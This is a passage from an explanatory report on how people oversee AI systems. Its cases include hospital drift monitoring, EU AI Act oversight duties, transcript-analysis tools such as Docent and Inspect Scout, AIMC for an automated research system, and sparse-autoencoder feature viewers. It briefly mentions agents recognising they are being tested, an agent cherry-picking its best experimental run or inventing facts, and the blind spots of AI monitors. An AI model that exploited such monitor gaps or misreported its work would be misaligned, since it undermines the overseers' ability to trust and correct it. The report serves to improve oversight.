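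The groups then designed paper versions of the interface they wanted. They wanted to know exactly what their job was, understand how the AI reached its marks and where it was weak, contribute something that mattered, and have contact with other people and with the AI. Their designs included filters, confidence scores and progress bars. Two groups left out a button for accepting or rejecting each mark to avoid being drawn back into marking. A feature called the "Board of Shame" let markers share strange answers. Some participants wanted the AI to have a friendly character, in one case a dancing penguin, but Faas and colleagues warn that this could lead overseers to rely on it too much.

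Faas and colleagues compared these requests with SMART, a model from work psychology in which good work is stimulating, gives people mastery and autonomy, connects them with others, and makes tolerable demands. The comparison suggests that the number of cases was only part of the workload problem. Participants also overloaded themselves by trying to make sure every mark was right, and were even willing to finish the job in their free time. An interface that showed which cases to check and when to stop might have helped.

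More autonomy would not necessarily have helped. Participants could already check the answers however they liked, but they were unsure what they were responsible for, so this freedom added to their frustration.

People are also bad at passive monitoring over long periods, and SMART predicts that repetitive checking will reduce motivation. Faas and colleagues suggest that designers consider giving overseers a more varied set of cases, including ambiguous ones. This may keep overseers alert, but they could then miss errors in dull cases. Some participants proposed checking whatever was easiest or most fun. Mixing in some randomly chosen cases would probably be safer.

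The workshops are useful for finding out what irritates overseers, but they didn't test whether any of the designs would help them catch more errors. Participants also did the task only once, while a real overseer might do it every day for years.

### A hospital whose patients change

The workshop participants checked a single batch of answers, but a model in daily use can start to fail because the cases reaching it have changed. Gaube and colleagues say, for instance, that a model for head scans may do badly on patients who have had surgery. Suppose a hospital using such a model becomes the regional centre for brain surgery. These invented figures cover 1,000 scans a month that show no new bleeding.

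| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scans of patients with recent surgery | 50 | 250 |
| Other scans | 950 | 750 |
| False alarms after surgery (40%) | 20 | 100 |
| False alarms on other scans (4%) | 38 | 30 |
| All false alarms | 58 | 130 |

False alarms more than double, although the model hasn't changed and is as accurate as before on each type of patient. A development view that still used the original test scans would not show the increase, because those scans contain the old mix of patients. An oversight view has to show live results over time, broken down by type of patient.

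The interface also needs alerts, since nobody will watch a chart all day. If the hospital has ten radiologists, each would see false alarms rise from about one a week to three, which could easily seem like chance. The weekly total would rise from about 13 to 30. An alert set to go off at 25 would almost never do so under the old conditions, and it would probably catch this change in the first full week. An equally cautious alert based on one radiologist's cases would need six false alarms in a week, which would happen only about one week in twelve even after the change.

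To work out what has changed after an alert, the team needs a history of overrides that includes the reason for each one and some information about the patient. A senior radiologist who finds "old surgery" in a dozen comments should see the cause quickly, while an engineer who sees only that overrides are rising might start by checking the scanner.

The team then needs a way to stop the model or to escalate the problem to someone who can. Switching the model off completely would also remove its help with patients it handles well. In the example by Gaube and colleagues, the clinical lead suspends the model only for the affected kind of case, tells the hospital's digital team and reports the problem to the vendor.

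The engineers who receive that report have to be able to use it, so the interface should let the radiologist send the affected scans, the reasons for the overrides and the model's version number together. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) recommends that developers track a model's drift and stability while the organisations using it check that it is safe in their work. But it warns that keeping data in separate places may limit monitoring across organisations. In this example, the vendor may not know what the hospital knows, that its patients have changed. The chart should also mark the date of each new version so that people don't confuse the effect of the update with another change in the patients.

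Override histories contain only the errors that people catch. If the model misses a bleed and the radiologist agrees with it, nobody records an override. Experts often accept wrong outputs, so a falling override rate may mean that the model has improved or that people have stopped checking it. The hospital could tell which by having someone read a random sample of scans without seeing the model's output, and by checking what doctors later found in the same patients.

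### What hospitals and clinics have found

Some hospitals have already built parts of such a view. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a dashboard in Montreal where doctors can rate any model output as they review it. A negative rating opens a short questionnaire about the reason. The dashboard plots approval week by week, and a rate below a chosen threshold triggers a re-examination. A separate list shows when a model failed to run on a scan and why, because a busy doctor could otherwise assume that no warning means the model found nothing. If doctors mostly rate the outputs that annoy them, though, the approval rate will make the model look worse than it is.

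In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) describe a standard way to record every use of a medical model, including its inputs and outputs, users' feedback and, where possible, the patient's outcome. In an intensive care unit in Bern, they applied it to a model that warns of failing circulation or breathing, and collected 223,840 records on 212 patients over 114 days.

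Clinicians there had reported frequent alarms right after patients arrived, and 16.5% of all alarms in the log did come in the first hour after admission. Patients who stayed stable set off early alarms about as often as those who later deteriorated, so the alarms were of little use, and doctors were already paying close attention then. The team stopped sending doctors first-hour alarms.

The log also showed a fault that nobody at the bedside could see. The longer a patient had gone without a laboratory test, the lower the risk the model predicted, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Noori and colleagues also found that laboratory testing increased after alarms. In principle, the model could therefore rate an untested patient as low risk, so that no alarm went off and the patient remained untested.

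In Bern, clinicians noticed the early alarms without a dashboard, and the log provided the evidence for changing them. Researchers, however, saw the effect of missing tests only when they compared many patients. The pilot is a good example of the two kinds of oversight supporting each other. But it had a research team to analyse the records, and a hospital that only installed the logging software might have nobody to ask the right questions.

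Monitoring at Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, revealed a problem with how clinicians used its AI tool. The tool, AI Consult, gives them red, yellow or green feedback as they record a visit. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinical leaders could see the inputs, the colours and the final patient notes for more than 8,000 uses a day. They tracked how often visits ended with a red warning still in place. They reviewed the red warnings, found them generally of high quality, and were concerned that clinicians often didn't act on them. Penda coached its staff to write their notes during the visit and to consult the tool before moving on to the next step.

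The "left in red" rate is a clever measure because it tracks what people did after a warning, which an accuracy figure leaves out, but it can't show why. The clinicians might have missed the warning, seen it without reading it, or read it and disagreed, and each explanation calls for a different remedy.

Hospitals with this much monitoring are probably unusual. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) describe current monitoring of clinical AI as often manual, sporadic and reactive. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after release. Some hospitals may monitor tools that came without a plan, but they would have to decide for themselves what to track.

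### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act will make human oversight compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording. It is addressed mainly to providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, who must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

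- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

The article doesn't prescribe a particular chart, but an interface that showed only one case at a time would make many anomalies hard to detect, including the false alarms after brain surgery. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

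A separate article covers deployers, the organisations that use a system. Under the original wording on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. A hospital that kept only six months of logs could not use them to compare this winter's patients with last winter's. Banks can meet the general monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that already apply to them under financial law.

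None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in national systems for governance and compliance assessment. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that these include credit assessment. For high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as many medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

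Systems already in use before the relevant date are subject to the duties only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank that launched its credit model in early 2027 and didn't change the design could therefore avoid these particular duties for years.

The law may also put too much of the burden on providers. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. For example, a provider can display a warning about over-reliance, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist must read per hour.

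### Does the display matter much?

There is a good case that authority, time and staffing matter far more than the display. Gaube and colleagues point out that productivity targets can reward overseers for accepting outputs quickly. Oversight can then create an illusion of control, in which people take the blame for harm they had no real power to prevent. An attractive dashboard might make this worse by convincing managers that someone is dealing with the problem.

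The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes a similar point about companies that offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It says they need to name the reviewer and specify what that person can decide, what should trigger an intervention and how to escalate a problem. It says they also need to record what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A short written document could cover almost all of this.

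The display affects how many errors an overseer can catch in the time available. Suppose eight of the 82 marks in the workshop task were wrong, and an overseer had time to check 20 answers properly. A random selection would include about two of the wrong marks. If the screen listed the most doubtful answers first, and the top 20 included six of the wrong marks, the overseer could catch three times as many. This works only if the ranking is good, and a model can assign high confidence to a wrong mark.

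The hospital evidence suggests that what the interface must provide depends on the kind of fault. More time at the bedside would not have shown the doctors in Bern that the model rated untested patients as safer, because they needed records of many patients to see that pattern. At Penda, by contrast, the warnings were already on the screen and generally good, and the clinics responded by coaching people. Time and authority probably matter more than a better chart for judging single cases, but authority won't help with slow or scattered faults until somebody can see them.

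An organisation could find the weak point in its oversight by running a drill. It would feed altered cases to a copy of the model, send the results to the oversight screen without affecting real decisions, and time how long staff took to notice the fault and then to get permission to stop the model. If they noticed within a day but needed three weeks to get permission, spending money on a new dashboard would do little to shorten the delay.

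## Do shared views work for language models and AI agents?

The bank's credit model takes sixty facts about an applicant and returns a score. Suppose the bank replaces it with an AI agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools. The agent reads the applicant's bank statements, looks up the employer and writes a two-page recommendation. A confusion matrix could still count the wrong refusals, but if the agent invented a late payment and refused someone who would have defaulted anyway, the matrix would count that refusal as correct. Written documents don't have a fixed list of inputs, so there is no existing column for errors such as misreading a pension statement. Somebody has to read the text and decide what to count before anyone can chart those errors.

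AI agents usually produce too much text for people to read it all. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes agent tests at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The tests produce thousands of transcripts, or step-by-step records of what an agent did, each dozens of pages long. At 40 pages each, 2,000 transcripts would take someone reading 200 pages a day more than a year. Designers therefore often have a second AI read the transcripts first, and people look at charts of what it reports.

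### Overseeing an automated scientist

*AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) applies this approach to an AI system that writes research papers. The Fully Automated Research System (FARS), from the company Analemma, generates an idea, designs and runs the experiments, and writes up the results. Starting on 12 February 2026, it ran for more than 417 hours and produced over 166 papers, about one every two and a half hours. Pal and Mueller began their study while FARS was still running, so they used the first 103 papers.

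AIMC has five design goals. It should combine the papers with their reviews, scores and other data, and show them in linked views. It should reveal patterns that appear only across many papers. It should help people monitor the system, diagnose its faults and choose what to read closely, and it should give developers information for improving the system later.

The processing has three parts. One converts each paper into an embedding, groups similar papers and extracts their topics. Another collects the criticisms in the reviews and counts how often they occur together. The last combines review scores with research areas and an estimate of each paper's novelty. The results are shown in seven main views.

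| View | Made from | What it helps people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality distribution | Review scores | See how good the papers are overall |
| Weakness network | Review comments | See which faults tend to occur together |
| Weakness comparison | Review comments and scores | Find the faults most typical of low-scoring papers |
| Weakness evolution | Review comments over time | Check whether faults are becoming rarer |
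| Theme evolution | Embeddings and keywords | Follow changes in what the system studies |
| Domain comparison | Research areas and review scores | Find the fields where papers are weaker |
| Novelty-impact map | Keywords and review scores | Choose papers for an expert to read |

In the case study, 78 of the 103 papers (75.7%) scored between 5.0 and 6.0, which Pal and Mueller call acceptable, and very few scored higher. Low-scoring papers more often had weak comparisons with existing methods, missing references to related work and too little statistical testing. Over time, thin descriptions of methods became less common, while testing on only one task or dataset became more common.

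The novelty estimate depends on how rare a paper's keywords are within the collection:

novelty = average of (1 / number of times each keyword occurs)

A paper whose three keywords occur once, twice and twenty times would get (1 + 0.5 + 0.05) / 3, or about 0.52. The score measures novelty only against FARS's other papers, so a paper could score highly because FARS had rarely covered its subject, even if people had published thousands of papers on it.

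### One AI seen through another

The review scores came from PaperReview.ai, an automated reviewer. A GPT model from OpenAI then extracted the weaknesses from its written reviews, and the researchers checked and standardised these by hand. Checking the list against the reviews could catch a criticism GPT had misquoted or made up, but not a fault the automated reviewer had missed. Six of the seven views depend on those reviews, so a person using AIMC mostly sees another AI's assessment of FARS.

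Pal and Mueller suggest that sound methods, more than novelty, separate the stronger papers from the weaker ones. But the same reviewer supplied both the criticisms and the scores, so the comparison may only show which criticisms it makes when it gives low scores. Later papers also scored higher, perhaps because the research improved or because the papers came to suit the reviewer better.

The novelty-impact map uses the review score as its measure of impact and divides the papers at the median of each measure. A flawed paper that the reviewer liked would probably get a human reader if it were also novel, because the map recommends novel, high-scoring papers to experts. If it scored low on novelty, the map would group it with the solid but routine papers, which people have the least reason to open.

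AIMC also uses only the papers and reviews, not the code or experiment records, so all seven views could look normal even if a paper reported a result that its code had never produced. Pal and Mueller plan to add experiment logs and multiple reviewers. They warn that errors by the AI author and the AI reviewer may compound, and say the tool should guide expert review, not replace it.

No outside scientist seems to have tested AIMC. Pal and Mueller demonstrated it on only one system and say domain experts have not yet formally evaluated it. One useful test would be fairly easy to run because FARS publishes its code. Scientists could examine 20 randomly chosen papers and their code without seeing the scores, then compare the faults they found with those on the charts.

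### Searching and labelling transcripts

An AI agent's transcript can reveal faults that don't appear in the finished paper, such as running an experiment five times and reporting only the best result. One transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* introduces Docent, a tool for searching transcripts.

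A Docent user asks a question in plain English, and a coding agent turns it into a series of steps. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* gives an example with 100 transcripts:

1. A database query selects the transcripts.
2. A language model reads each one separately and summarises any mistakes in a sentence or two.
3. Another query gathers the 100 summaries.
4. A language model sorts the summaries into five to ten categories.

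If these were transcripts of the bank's lending agent, the officer could read ten headings instead of thousands of pages. However, the model writing the headings would work only from the first model's summaries, so a mistake missing from them could not appear in any category.

Docent has several safeguards against bad summaries. Users can read the exact instructions behind each step and can choose to approve the language-model steps before they run. Summaries can cite particular passages, and clicking on a result opens the transcript. Users can also label transcripts, for instance as a "match" for some behaviour, and add an explanation. The team can then measure how often the AI agrees with those labels. Labelling would suit the risk officer, since it takes knowledge of lending and no programming.

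Citations protect against invented faults much better than against missed ones. The officer can click on a claim that the agent misread a pension statement and see whether it did, but if the AI missed a misreading, there is no claim to click on. Some omissions also come from the default settings, which give the AI all of a transcript's messages but none of its metadata, such as the score or task details.

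Transluce warns that a language model is more likely to make things up when the data don't contain the answer. If asked to compare two transcripts, it will probably describe a difference even if there isn't one. Transluce's documentation recommends having the model assess each transcript separately, then letting a person judge from the resulting chart.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* is a similar open-source tool, and the AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* gives a procedure for using it. According to Meridian Labs, the tool's scanners use either a language model or fixed text patterns to look for problems such as a badly configured test, or signs that an agent has recognised it is being tested. Users can check a scanner's accuracy against examples that people have labelled. These features are sensible, but we can't tell from them whether an officer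 and an engineer would catch more faults with the tool than without it.

AI agents can also contribute to the shared view. In *Treadstone* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a person and five AI agents post claims and charts about a dataset to a feed modelled on social media, and reply to one another. The person can steer the agents by liking a post. In a study, 24 people explored data for half an hour with Treadstone and half an hour with ChatGPT. Eighteen said Treadstone supported exploration better, though 15 found ChatGPT easier to use. One participant said "my role shifted to an idea provider", while another felt overwhelmed when several agents posted at once.

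Lee and colleagues describe this as a shift from operator to supervisor, but they didn't measure whether people noticed wrong claims, which is a large part of a supervisor's job. Each session also had only one human analyst. A language model labels the posts as evidence or insight and marks which ones support or contradict each other, so even the record of how the group reached a conclusion is partly an AI's interpretation. The researchers acknowledge the risk of over-reliance and suggest making conclusions harder to accept while keeping the agents easy to steer.

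### Naming what is inside a model

Other shared views show what happens inside a model while it works. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, *x*, which people can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a longer one, *f*, in which most entries are zero:

*f* = σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

Training adjusts the weights *W* and *b* so that the reconstruction *x̂* is close to the original *x*. In common versions, the function σ keeps only the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Researchers call the entries of *f* features, although they aren't inputs like age or salary. Ideally, each feature responds to a single recognisable thing, such as legal language, and a person or an AI can name the feature from the text that activates it.

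Neuronpedia is a public website where people can search more than 50 million of these features and similar patterns. Each has a page showing the text that activates it most strongly, with a link that users can share or add to a list. Users can strengthen or weaken a feature and see how the model's answers change. They can also vote on explanations of features and add their own. The site hosts work from organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Alibaba.

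Public naming once played a larger part in Neuronpedia. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, describes an early version of the site as having a game in which players explained the neurons of GPT-2, a small language model. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. This suggests that people could add to what automated explanations provided, although language models did the scoring. Lin dropped the game in early 2024 to focus on serving researchers.

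### What biologists and doctors have found

Neuronpedia lists almost only language models, so biologists and doctors have had to look elsewhere. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, has a public viewer for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all domains of life. Its *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* shows the model's features across 100 bacterial genomes. *Interpreting Evo 2*, from the AI company Goodfire, describes how Goodfire worked with Arc scientists to match features to known biology. They found features for the parts of DNA that code for proteins, for common protein shapes, and for prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's.

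In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested whether the prophage feature reliably detects prophages. The team, mainly from the US National Institutes of Health and the University of Utah, included biologists and medical researchers. They ran the published feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. It responded cleanly at the prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or responded to something else.

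On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the feature scored 0.636. A classifier that used Evo 2 in a more ordinary way scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79. The feature is clearly related to prophages, but a biologist who had seen only the clean genomes would trust it too much. Lindsey and colleagues used the feature directly rather than through the website, so their result is evidence about the feature's name, not about the viewer. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, published a year after the model's release, describes outside uses of the model, including work on Alzheimer's disease and farm animals, but none involves the viewer.

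Features in other biological models often match what scientists already know. *GOLF* (Walton, Tsui and colleagues, 2025) studied mutations in a protein linked to glaucoma. The features most associated with harmless mutations responded to water-repelling amino acids, which help hold the protein together. The researchers say experiments are still needed to show that these features reflect real causes.

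A match with known biology can also be shallow. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) presents two public atlases of features from models of single cells. Biological annotations were found for 45–59% of the features, but regulatory specificity was only 6.2%. The features mostly reflected a cell's overall state and contained little information about which genes control which others. Someone browsing the feature names could easily overestimate what the models had learned.

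Medical models have the same problem with names. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) studied MAIRA-2, which drafts reports on chest X-rays. They had GPT-4o name the model's 16,384 features from the accompanying text alone, because researchers had questioned GPT-4o's ability to read X-rays. They tested each name by having a language model use it to predict when the feature would be active.

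Only 1.8% of the features scored above 0.75 on a measure combining precision and recall, while 46% scored below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. One of the best names described the placement or removal of chest tubes, but 17 features shared the description "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings", which would fit many X-ray reports. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one that could also use the images might do better.

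Medical experts have had more success with selected features. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five experts used AI-written descriptions to predict whether features of a medical search model would be active in particular passages. Their combined answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. But the researchers had drawn the 30 features from the 60 that scored highest for interpretability, so the result doesn't apply to a typical feature.

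*Histoscope* presents an open-source tool for inspecting the features of a model that analyses tissue images. In a blinded test, two pathologists judged that 82% of the image sets they saw showed a single concept, and they confirmed all 50 that the tool had labelled this way. Of these studies, this is the closest to doctors inspecting a model through a shared tool. It shows that the features made sense to pathologists, but it does not show that seeing them would help a pathologist notice a wrong diagnosis. It is hard to find cases in which an outside doctor or biologist used a public feature viewer to detect a fault in a working model.

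### Coverage and hidden faults

AI-made summaries can greatly increase coverage. Suppose the bank has 5,000 transcripts and the agent made a serious mistake in 50 of them. An officer who read 100 at random would expect to find one. If an AI scanner flagged 80% of the faulty transcripts and 2% of the others, the officer would have 139 to read, and 40 of them would contain a serious mistake. To find that many by reading at random, the officer would have to read about 4,000 transcripts.

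The other ten mistakes would be among the 4,861 transcripts that the scanner had passed. If the officer read 100 of those as a check, they would have only about a one-in-five chance of finding at least one. Labelled examples give a better estimate of how often the scanner misses mistakes, but the bank would need many of them. If the scanner caught 16 out of 20 known mistakes, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 94%.

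The missed mistakes are also unlikely to be random. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a medical system that must distinguish "the patient received 3 doses" from "the patient received 8 doses". The difference may be present inside the model yet barely change its features, so a doctor looking at the features would see almost the same picture for both patients. A scanner for pension statements could have a similar weakness, and might miss all the mistakes that matter most to the officer even if it catches 80% of mistakes overall.

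Some researchers now ask AI to make judgements that domain experts would otherwise make. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), AI agents rated features of chest X-rays on whether they were misleading clues to a collapsed lung. One such clue is a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition. A model that looks for drains may therefore miss untreated patients. The agents' instructions listed drains, wires, text on the image and several other likely clues. An AI can check thousands of features against a list like this, which would be a poor use of a doctor's time. A doctor's knowledge is more useful for adding clues that are missing from the list.

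The officer could contribute in the same way by reading some complete transcripts, chosen at random, before seeing any summary of them. A sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 5% of transcripts. If the officer recognised the fault, the engineer could write a scanner for it and run it on all 5,000. To have the same chance of seeing a fault that affects 1%, the officer would have to read 299 transcripts, or about 12,000 pages at 40 pages each. For rarer faults, the bank would have to rely mostly on the AI's reading or wait for customer complaints.
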